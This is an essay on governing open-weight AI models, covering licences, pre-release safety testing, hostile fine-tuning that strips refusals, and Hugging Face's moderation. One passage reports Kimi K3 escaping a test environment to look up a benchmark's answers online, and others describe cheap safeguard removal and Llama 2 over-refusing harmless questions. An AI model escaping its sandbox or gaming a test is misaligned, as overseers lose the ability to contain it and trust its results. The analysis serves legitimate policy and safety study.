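These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers assumed that an application must include the terms of a machine-learning licence. The conflict rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2% when they applied European Commission compatibility rules, which don't cover such licences properly. A developer can also release an application's code under an MIT licence and tell users to download the model from Hugging Face, where they will find the original terms. That developer hasn't distributed the weights or removed their licence. A missing licence also doesn't mean that anyone used the model for a forbidden purpose.

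Copyleft licences survived much more often than machine-learning licences. The reason might be two decades of enforcement, or it might equally be that developers who like copyleft choose it for their own work anyway.

The later study by Jewitt and colleagues measured compliance with a much lighter obligation. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require people who redistribute a work to include the licence text and copyright notice. Only 3.2% of 4,077 permissively licensed models on Hugging Face had both, compared with 74.2% of 16,408 applications on GitHub. The design of the two sites probably explains much of the difference. GitHub offers to add a full licence file when someone creates a repository, while on Hugging Face an uploader can simply name a licence in the model card's settings.

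Jewitt and colleagues warn that without the licence text, ordinary copyright may apply and make reuse unauthorised. That follows only if copyright protects the weights. If it doesn't, a missing licence leaves the next user freer and further weakens the developer's restrictions. In either case, uploaders often fail to include a short text file, so they can't be relied on to pass on a list of forbidden uses.

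### The open-source objection

The Open Source Initiative objects to use restrictions on principle. Under its definition, an open-source software licence may not discriminate against people or fields of activity, and must allow uses such as business and genetic research. When people ask whether they can stop evil people from using their program, the Initiative answers that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too". That freedom includes modifying a model's safeguards. In 2023, Meta described Llama 2 as open source, and the Initiative replied that it was not.

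Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, also argues that use restrictions are impractical because an operating system combines thousands of programs. If each author banned whatever they disapproved of, nobody could keep track of what the whole system allowed. Even one vague restriction can cause trouble. The licence for the original software for JSON, a widely used data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Debian treats the licence as non-free, and Apache stopped allowing new code under it in 2016, because nobody could say what counted as evil.

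RAIL licences are more specific, but they have some of the same problems. A ban on disparaging people could apply to a satirist, and a ban on harmful output could apply to a researcher who needs harmful examples to train a filter. Such clauses are most likely to worry careful users with lawyers, since someone planning a fraud is already prepared to break the criminal law.

Supporters of use restrictions reply that a clause can signal a norm even if nobody sues. Modifiers can see from it what the developer considers unacceptable, other users can cite it when they object, and a host has a reason to remove a file. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, connect Hugging Face's promotion of licensing to its efforts to deal with harmful models. However, they call the industry's use of licences for moderation creative but potentially unsustainable.

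This reply is plausible for companies whose lawyers read a licence before anyone builds a product on the model, but less convincing for hobbyists. Ostrom would not call a clause a rule if few of the people it affects knew about it. Someone who modifies Gemma and replaces its licence with MIT may never have read Google's terms, and the next person to download the modified model sees only the MIT label.

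## What developers do before they publish weights

Developers have far more control over a model before they publish its weights than a licence gives them afterwards. Laws now require some of the largest developers to report on their precautions, but the five steps below are voluntary for most developers who publish weights. The steps appear in the order a developer would take them.

| Step | Main cost to the developer | Who can verify it |
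|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Lost useful material, and a new training run if the filter fails | Almost nobody, unless the developer publishes the data |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Specialists' time and suitable tests | Outsiders with early access, or anyone once the weights are public |
| Test again after hostile fine-tuning | Extra training, which can be very expensive | Anyone with the weights and enough money |
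| Release in stages or behind a gate | Delay and fewer early users | Anyone can see the dates and the gate, but only those given access know what they found |
| Publish a risk report | Writing time, and possibly bad publicity | Anyone can read it, but checking it means repeating the tests |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a training-data filter that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also threw out many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes material on an entire scientific field, and less well against toxic language or narrow topics. A model trained on filtered data can still use a dangerous paper that somebody gives it.

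The main alternative to filtering the training data is to train a finished model to refuse requests or "unlearn" a subject. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have undone the best of these defences with several hundred steps (adjustments of the weights) of fine-tuning. Filtering lasts longer, and in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which a filtered language model needed up to 10,000 steps to regain what it had lost. But they estimate that the computing would cost less than $100, so filtering mostly stops people who lack the right data or skills.

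Staging a release gives outsiders time to test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on a joint British and American test of the model's hacking ability. According to TechInformed, the testers gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later published the weights. People can learn about a model's risks from such a test before the release becomes irreversible, but the developer still decides whether to publish.

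### GPT-2, BLOOM and Llama

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

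Others soon tried to copy the full model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his version, but OpenAI and other researchers persuaded him not to. Two graduate students at Brown University published theirs in August 2019, after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's restraint therefore delayed a public model of that size by only about six months.

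More than 1,000 researchers took part in the BigScience collaboration, which released BLOOM in 2022. Before the release, they agreed on a RAIL licence, wrote an ethical charter and documented where the training data came from. They concentrated on bias, data rights and documentation, and the model was not capable enough for tests of dangerous abilities to seem urgent.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a public download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. That July, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including businesses.

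### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before publishing its two gpt-oss open-weight language models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could turn the larger one into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

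The researchers first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

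The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Hacking practice hardly helped, and every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version reached the High level.

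Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But they may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could do, because their training sets were fairly small and they did not try training gpt-oss on the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The filtering seems to have achieved little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biological datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without these cuts.

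OpenAI chose most of the tests, ran them and decided to publish the weights. Outsiders can now use the weights to repeat the tests, but few have a million dollars to spend on that. A smaller developer could at least afford to remove its own model's refusals and see what the model will then do. Few seem to do this, or at least to report it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

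### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot tried to weaken a dangerous ability, hacking, before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model got better at hacking as Moonshot trained it more, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in a late stage of general training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both from the training of the version meant for release and kept the general coding tasks.

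Moonshot then tested two versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model supplied. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the version trained without it.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Moonshot's cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since then (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). But they moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, to below it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim, which was to avoid extending what open models can do, rather than to release a model that can't hack.

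The weights were on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face by 4 November 2026. Anyone can test the published version, but the comparison is much harder to check because Moonshot used a private test and its own uncut model. The comparison also doesn't show how cheaply someone could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning the model on hacking tasks.

### Biological models and missing viruses

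Researchers have studied this question in biology. A protein language model learns from protein sequences much as an ordinary language model learns from text, and it can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Such models help design medicines but might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. They are usually small, and their developers typically publish the weights.

The usual safeguard is to filter the training data. The makers of Evo 2, which models DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The makers of ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* examined how well Evo 2's exclusion lasts by fine-tuning the model on the kind of sequences it was missing and testing it before and after. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one difficulty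 with such experiments is that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its training data had included the viruses.

Researchers trained matching pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In the largest pair, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 across 31 tests on viral proteins. Results on other proteins barely changed. The effect grew with model size, but most of it came from one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. For influenza and its relatives, the filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

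Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins recovered the lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing, even in the most expensive case. An attacker would also need suitable sequences and some expertise, but public databases hold the sequences of many viruses.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, reported in 2025 that only about 3% of some 370 biological models had any safeguards.

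### How many developers document risks

The broadest evidence on models in general concerns the last step, the published report. For *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues scanned 456,545 usable models that were on Hugging Face in June 2024. Ignoring placeholders such as "More information needed", they found that only 15.9% of the models came with an evaluation of any kind, and 2.2% with a description of risks or limitations.

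Those figures are better evidence about ordinary uploads than about the most capable models. Individuals had contributed about 88% of the models, many of which nobody else would ever use, so a missing risk section on a hobbyist's speech recogniser, for example, is little cause for concern. The study also left out gated models such as Llama.

Among 789 models that competed on Hugging Face's main leaderboard, the more accurate ones were less likely to come with a description of their risks. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy went with 53% lower odds of a risk section, after the researchers adjusted for size, popularity and other differences. Companies' models also had lower odds in this group. The leaderboard ranked models by accuracy, so admitting a weakness did not improve a developer's ranking. But in a wider sample of 7,092 models, those published with an evaluation had about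 2.5 times the odds of including a description of risks. This suggests that developers who test at all tend to report some of what they find.

Better-known models have fuller documentation, but the safety sections are often thin. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that more than 90% had the technical sections, while safety-critical sections often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) criticizes many safety sections for warning that a model may produce harmful content without saying how anyone tested it. Readers can't check such warnings or learn much from them.

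### American, Chinese and European developers

The same paper found that the amount of safety language in a model card depends more on who made the model than on how popular it is. Meta and Google use more of it than Alibaba's Qwen team. Counting words is a crude measure, however, and other comparisons show no clear split by country. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, gave Meta and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and DeepSeek, a D for safety. The same month, Stanford researchers and their colleagues published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than safety. Two American developers of open-weight models scored very differently on it, with IBM getting 95 points out of 100 and Meta 31. The French company Mistral got 18.

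Companies from all three regions have made voluntary promises. In May 2024, 16 of them, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made similar commitments through an industry association. Neither document sets a penalty for companies that break their commitments.

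A more detailed Chinese proposal appeared in November 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, wrote it for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. They argue that an ability which is tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one, so developers of open weights should set a lower limit. They sort models into three zones:

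- Green: the developer can publish the weights, provided the risk stays acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards.
- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages or to approved users.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

They also say it is necessary to test models for dangerous abilities after hostile fine-tuning, a stricter standard than most open-weight developers have publicly met. However, they leave the risk limits to a "holistic judgment" that includes how well society could cope with misuse, so an outsider would struggle to prove that a company had put a model in the wrong zone.

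Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice because, by Z.ai's own account, the company gave the model to vetted security partners first and published the weights last. The delay was useful, but Vonk estimates that removing the model's safeguards costs about $1,200, so whatever Z.ai did to strengthen them in that time did not last once others had the weights.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, so Chinese companies' practices matter most. Z.ai and Moonshot have each published an account of their precautions, and gpt-oss remains the best-documented American case. European developers of comparable open models that have reported as much are harder to find.

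### Why some developers take these steps

Developers might take precautions because they believe in them, because they want a good reputation, because customers ask for them, or because they expect a law to require them. Developers who act only because they expect a law might stop if it no longer seems likely.

Developers' own beliefs best explain the early and academic cases. Leahy decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2 although no law prohibited publication and he had no customers to please. Evo 2's developers made their model less useful to virologists, though no law required them to. Biologists also have a longer tradition of worrying about dangerous research. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins signed commitments that included buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

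The companies do not appear to agree about hacking, though. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and a few months later Moonshot removed security data from its model. Both argued that open models help defenders. Two leading developers in the same country did opposite things and each described its choice as responsible, so there is no settled norm for either to break.

Concern for its reputation probably influenced Moonshot. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 attracted scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Two months later, Moonshot publicised its cuts and the figures behind them. But concern for reputation encourages precautions that people can see and admire, and the leaderboard study suggests that developers can gain more attention from a high score than from a candid risk section.

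There is little sign that customers demand these steps. CAISI reported that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had less than 5% of the downloads of gpt-oss and only 10% of those of DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's fame and the smaller size of gpt-oss are more likely explanations for its lead than OpenAI's careful testing, because DeepSeek R1 also had far more downloads than Kimi K2 Thinking without comparable tests. Businesses might still ask about safety privately before signing a contract, and download counts wouldn't show that.

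The timing of the Chinese cases is consistent with developers expecting a law. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought tighter Chinese regulation might be imminent. Z.ai staged its release in August, and Moonshot announced its cuts in October. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) had already raised the possibility that Beijing would restrict open releases to protect national interests. Moonshot had good reason to look responsible to both Beijing and Washington, since the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

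However, the models also became much better at hacking over the same months, which would have worried a developer with sincere beliefs just as much, so the evidence can't show whether developers were acting on belief or anticipating new laws. Anticipation of laws does not explain the precautions taken with GPT-2 or Evo 2. But companies began to publicise their precautions when governments were paying attention, which belief alone does not explain. Most plausibly, researchers started these practices out of conviction, and companies now follow them partly to protect their reputations and their freedom to publish.

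### Whether skipping the steps costs anything

Developers who do less don't seem to suffer for it. Qwen is by far the most popular base for new derivatives, although its model cards contain relatively little about safety. Tse and colleagues use DeepSeek R1 as an example of a model whose reasoning made misuse more practical while it remained open to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). It still became one of the best-known open models. Meta published the successor to the first Llama more freely, even though the first had leaked five months earlier. If developers faced any real penalty for skipping hostile fine-tuning tests, they would surely have followed OpenAI's example more quickly.

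Kimi K3 is a possible exception, since criticism of the model may have made Moonshot more careful, but Moonshot did not withdraw it.

Careful developers haven't lost much either. The larger gpt-oss model has had more than 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, even after the cuts, against 66.4% for the closed Claude Opus 5.5. A precaution that sacrifices so little is easier to keep up, even when nobody punishes those who skip it. Deeper cuts would be harder to sustain, because much of what a model needs to know to attack software is also useful for writing and defending it. A developer that really wanted to remove the ability to hack might have to give up some of the coding skill that attracts its users.

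## Who makes the rules on model-hosting sites, and who disputes them

A host can apply its rules to every model on its site, including derivatives whose makers have dropped the original licence. Two of Ostrom's principles bear on who should write these rules. They hold that a community should have clear membership and that the people bound by its rules should have a say in them.

### Who counts as a member

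Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* bind anyone who accesses, uses or buys its services, including people who only visit the website, whereas farmers on Valencia's canals belonged because they had land there. Someone who once downloaded a translation model has agreed to the same rules as Alibaba's Qwen team. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), reports more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models. Even if every model had a different uploader, about five in six users would never have published one.

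A boundary that includes everyone does not help decide who should have a say. Giving each account a vote would reward people for opening fake accounts. Hugging Face already forbids offering rewards for "likes", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, so it evidently expects some users to manipulate its popularity scores. Debian avoids this problem because its delegates decide who becomes a developer. Hugging Face could limit votes to people who have published models, but that would leave out downloaders and the targets of deepfakes.

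It is much clearer which models the rules cover. They apply to everything on Hugging Face and to nothing elsewhere.

### GPT-4chan and the first content policy

Hugging Face launched its model-sharing service without public terms, community guidelines or a content policy. Gorwa and Veale found that its first terms, dated 31 May 2021, contained very little about moderation. They banned content that was misleading or unlawful or that infringed anyone's rights, and they allowed the company to remove anything "at our sole discretion".

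A year later, in June 2022, the company had to decide a difficult case. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model fine-tuned on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He had already used the model to post more than 30,000 times on that board. A graduate student tried the online demo four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

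Critics confronted Kilcher on the Hugging Face discussion page for the model *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*. Kilcher argued from marginal risk, asking for "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that people could not cause with other free models or a list of swear words.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first kept the model online. The AI Incident Database quotes him as saying staff decided this "after a lot of internal debate". Their conditions were that Kilcher's model card and video warned about the model's problems and that nobody could run it directly on the site. Delangue thought researchers could learn from a model trained on such data. Engineers then rushed out the first version of Hugging Face's gate to limit access, and The Gradient reports that the company blocked the model completely soon afterwards. By then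 people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times, according to Fortune (2022).

One anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool". Many academics disagreed, and hundreds signed a statement by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University condemning the deployment of Kilcher's bot. Researchers therefore had a norm of sorts, but Hugging Face had no written rule that settled the case. Within days, its staff kept the model, then gated it, then blocked it, under pressure from people who had no formal role in the decision.

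Hugging Face published a content policy that August. It gave guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only invited public feedback. In June 2023 the company replaced it with a single list of restricted content that covered everything on the site. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes consent as a core value that applies both to what users see and to how people's identities are represented.

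Consent is a practical basis for rules on a site with users in many countries, because moderators who disagree about pornography can still ask whether the person depicted agreed to be shown. Consent is much less useful for judging hacking tools, since the eventual victims are unknown when someone uploads the model, and none of them would consent.

### What the policy forbids now

The current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, last captured it in October 2026 and had recorded no change.

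The policy bans sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent" and all sexual content involving minors, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. This clearly covers a sexual image of a real person who did not agree to it. An adapter that reproduces someone's face is a harder case because it produces sexual images only if a user asks for them, as 404 Media pointed out in 2025. In *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer said that models with explicit filenames that were designed to make pornographic images of celebrities violated the policy.

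GitHub's rule is broader than Hugging Face's. It bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" making such images, and its moderators consider how a project is configured and marketed. Besides the problem of its narrower wording, Hugging Face hosts tools that make these images. A watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman on request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

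The rule on malicious code bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malware. It does not settle what to do about a general-purpose model whose safeguards have been removed. Stokel-Walker notes that such a model wasn't necessarily designed for attacks.

Gorwa and Veale describe three things moderators could consider: what a model's maker intended, how people have actually misused it, and what it could be used for. The word "designed" refers to the maker's intentions, which moderators mostly have to infer from the model's name and description. Someone who modifies a model can therefore reduce the risk of removal by calling it "unrestricted" instead of "for offensive cyber". Judging models by what they could be used for would close this loophole, but it might also require Hugging Face to remove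 the original GLM-5.3, because testers got past its safeguards in most of their attempts.

Disputes between users usually begin in public. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a discussion on the model's page. Reports about comments go to the site's moderators instead. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* asks owners to make reasonable efforts to deal with reports, and the company says it intervenes in conflicts only when necessary.

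Reporting a problem publicly on a model's page is quick and easy, as Ostrom's principle on conflict resolution recommends, and it probably works well for a missing label or a broken file. It suits the target of a deepfake much less, because she would have to log in and describe the model in public, which could draw more people to it. The uploader could also block her from interacting with the page. Users who disagree with a moderation decision can email a complaint to the company or go to a certified outside dispute-settlement body. EU law created these bodies, so even dispute resolution does not rely on the community alone.

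### Being consulted and having a vote

Hugging Face listens to its users but writes the rules itself. The argument over GPT-4chan helped change the company's mind, and its 2023 newsletter promised "community-based processes" through which contributors and people affected by their work could "inform" limits on models. Staff from several teams drafted the 2023 policy, and the company invited users to email comments when it announced the result.

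Users have no vote on later changes either. The company can post a new version of the policy, and anyone still using the site ten days later is treated as having accepted it, according to ConductAtlas. The company may also moderate types of content that the policy doesn't list. Debian's developers, by contrast, can overrule their leader by a vote.

In August 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited a clause in the underlying project's licence that prohibited "political activities". The company published the takedown request but redacted part of it. After journalists covered the case, it restored some of the text and said the rightsholder had made the request. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether Chinese officials were behind it. They point out that the model could count as legitimate satire in other countries. Users could complain but could not overrule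 the staff.

A vote would not necessarily produce safer rules. Ostrom's irrigators voted knowing they could lose their own water, but Hugging Face's users would be voting largely on harms to others, and many want models without restrictions. Debian's developers rejected a ban on AI tools that many of them found useful, and Hugging Face's users might well vote to protect models whose safeguards have been removed. Giving users more power would bring the site closer to Ostrom's principle, but deepfake victims would still have no say unless the rules gave them one.

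### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, about $11.9 billion of this is for the company and up to $1 billion is in shares to keep its staff. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. The announcement mentioned improving safety and model evaluation, but not who would write the content policy.

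Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is expected to close in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). Reuters learned of the department's questions from two people familiar with the matter, and CNBC confirmed only that there was an inquiry (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*, 2026).

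The sale to Nvidia would take little formal power from users, because they have almost none now. Nvidia could rewrite Hugging Face's policy with ten days' notice, as the present owners can. However, Nvidia would have different interests from the present owners. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) says Hugging Face's staff would be "unnaturally incentivized to favor Nvidia and disfavor Nvidia's competitors". Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the site. If Hugging Face ever required safety tests before upload, Nvidia would be setting the test for its own models and its rivals'.

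It is hard to predict whether Nvidia would make the rules stricter. It sells more chips when people run more models, whether or not those models have safeguards. But it has warned that government restrictions on open-source AI and Chinese models could hurt its business, which gives it a reason to avoid scandals. My guess is that it would act first on sexual deepfakes, which embarrass it and earn it little, and more slowly on capable models that many of its customers want.

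Debian's members are better protected against a change of owner than Hugging Face's users are. Someone who bought all of Debian's servers would not acquire its developers' votes, and the developers could continue elsewhere under the same constitution. Hugging Face's users can copy their models to another host, but they can't take the site's audience with them.

### Is removing safeguards a breach?

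In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker. Many of their makers deny doing anything wrong. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool that removes refusals, calls those refusals "censorship". Weidmann says removing them only "turns a model into an answering machine".

One argument for this position is based on ownership. Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored language models, wrote in a 2023 blog post, *Uncensored Models*: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compared a model to a car or a knife, which owners can use as they choose. On this view, the person who misuses an answer is responsible for the harm, and the law can punish that person without restricting everyone else.

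This is a good argument for letting people alter their own copies, but a weaker one for publishing the results, because a host that declines to distribute a model doesn't restrict what people do on their own computers. Defenders of publishing can reply that without it, only experts would have the freedom Hartford wants, because most people lack the skill to alter a model. That is true, but the same lack of skill also keeps casual misusers from getting an altered model. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, objects that nearly the best capabilities are now available to anyone "regardless of intent".

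Refusals also hinder legitimate work. Hartford's examples include novelists whose characters do terrible things. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 on harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and it refused more than a third of them outright. Security researchers need to study attacks, and people who study refusals need models that don't refuse for comparison.

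A modifier could correct such mistakes without removing every refusal, for example by training a model to write violent fiction but not working malware. This takes more work, and someone has to decide where to draw the line. Modification may also be less necessary than it was. Ament and colleagues met no refusals in 2026 when they described their attacks on Firefox as a security exercise. This suggests that many researchers can manage with ordinary models, but equally that refusals do little to stop attackers who know how to phrase their requests.

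The objection about values is harder to answer. A few companies decide what their models will refuse, and those refusals apply to millions of people in other countries and cultures. Hartford wrote that "every demographic and interest group deserves their model". In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. A norm against removing any refusal would have forbidden this. Hugging Face's removal of the singing Xi Jinping suggests that leaving these decisions to hosts instead of developers would not make them neutral.

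People disagree about whether models should refuse requests involving politics or sex, but few people anywhere think that strangers should be able to get working ransomware or help with a pathogen. Weidmann calls all refusals censorship, which puts a question about Tiananmen Square in the same category as a request for malware. A tool that removes both kinds of refusal gives users more political freedom, but it also stops the model from refusing to help them write malware.

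Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusals work inside a model, says, "I honestly feel a bit torn." In a 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their findings made it slightly easier to remove safeguards, but argued that this did not substantially change the risks of open release because people could already remove them by fine-tuning. That was reasonable for the models of the time. Open models have since become much better at hacking, so a model with its refusals removed can now do more damage.

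The case against a safety norm is convincing if the norm would require every modified model to keep all of the original's refusals. It is much less convincing if the norm only rules out publishing versions of the most capable models that help with serious attacks or weapons. This narrower norm would not affect most fiction, political content or small models. However, hosts would have to test what each modified model still refuses, and nobody has got the people who modify models to agree on which refusals to keep.

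### Which norms people share

Hosts clearly share a norm against sexual deepfakes. Hugging Face and GitHub prohibit sexual images of people without their consent, and Civitai went further in 2025 by banning models of real people. Uploaders' agreement is less certain, since 404 Media found about 5,000 models of real people on Hugging Face that year. The prohibition has wide support in principle, but people still disagree about whether it covers an adapter that can also make innocent pictures.

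Few people object to labels and gates, perhaps because they let people share a model while acknowledging that it could do harm. Hugging Face has a "Not For All Audiences" tag that shows visitors a warning before they see the page. Even Audnai, an account that publishes models with their safeguards removed, makes users accept conditions before downloading one version of GLM-5.3. But uploaders mostly choose whether to use a gate, and few do, so gating is at best a weak norm that a host could strengthen.

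Many people recommend assessing and documenting risks, but few do it. Some large developers may expect it of each other, though an ordinary uploader who skips it has little reason to expect disapproval.

There is no general norm on filtering dangerous material out of training data. Moonshot and Z.ai, for example, made opposite choices about hacking material. Biologists are closer to agreement about viral sequences.

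People who share models have no common norm on keeping safeguards in derivatives. Some modifiers see removing safeguards as a service to users, and tags help those users find the modified models. Anyone who wants even the narrower norm would first have to persuade modifiers such as Weidmann, or get hosts to require it despite the modifiers' objections.

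## How violations are found and punished

A host can't enforce a rule against sexual deepfakes or attack tools unless it finds the files that break it. Violations are harder to spot on Hugging Face than on Valencia's canals, where a farmer waiting for water could see whether a neighbour's gate was open. Someone browsing Hugging Face sees a name, a description and a file of numbers, which may not show whether the model breaks a rule.

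### What a host can see

A moderator cannot tell from an adapter's weights that it makes pictures of a particular actress, or whether its maker intended it for film posters or pornography. To see what it produces, the moderator has to load it with the right image model and try prompts, perhaps including a trigger word that only the maker knows. These tests show what the adapter can do, but the moderator still has to guess its intended use.

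Names, tags and descriptions are quicker to check, but they come from the uploader, who can add any tag to a model, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*. Many modifiers describe their work accurately because they want an audience, but others hide it. When people copied models of real people from Civitai to Hugging Face, they used names such as "LORA" and "Test model". A moderator searching Hugging Face for actresses' names would probably have missed these models, and visitors needed an outside site to tell which was which. 404 Media could identify them because Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, supplied a spreadsheet of what Civitai had deleted.

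The alternative is to test the models themselves. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to find language models that answer harmful requests, but ruled out trying all 700,000 on Hugging Face because each takes at least ten minutes to install. Installing them all would take one machine more than 13 years. It may be enough to test the 44,000 or so repositories that account for nearly all downloads, which would take one machine about 306 days, or 31 machines ten days. Hugging Face could probably afford to test most of these, though the largest models need expensive hardware. This approach would still miss an adapter with six downloads.

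Lin and colleagues instead recorded which parent model and training data each model came from, then trained a program to infer whether it had safeguards. For example, if a model's card doesn't mention safeguards but lists harmful answers as training data, the model probably has no safeguards. The program correctly classified 98.9% of the models whose status the researchers already knew, compared with 74.2% for a search for words such as "uncensored".

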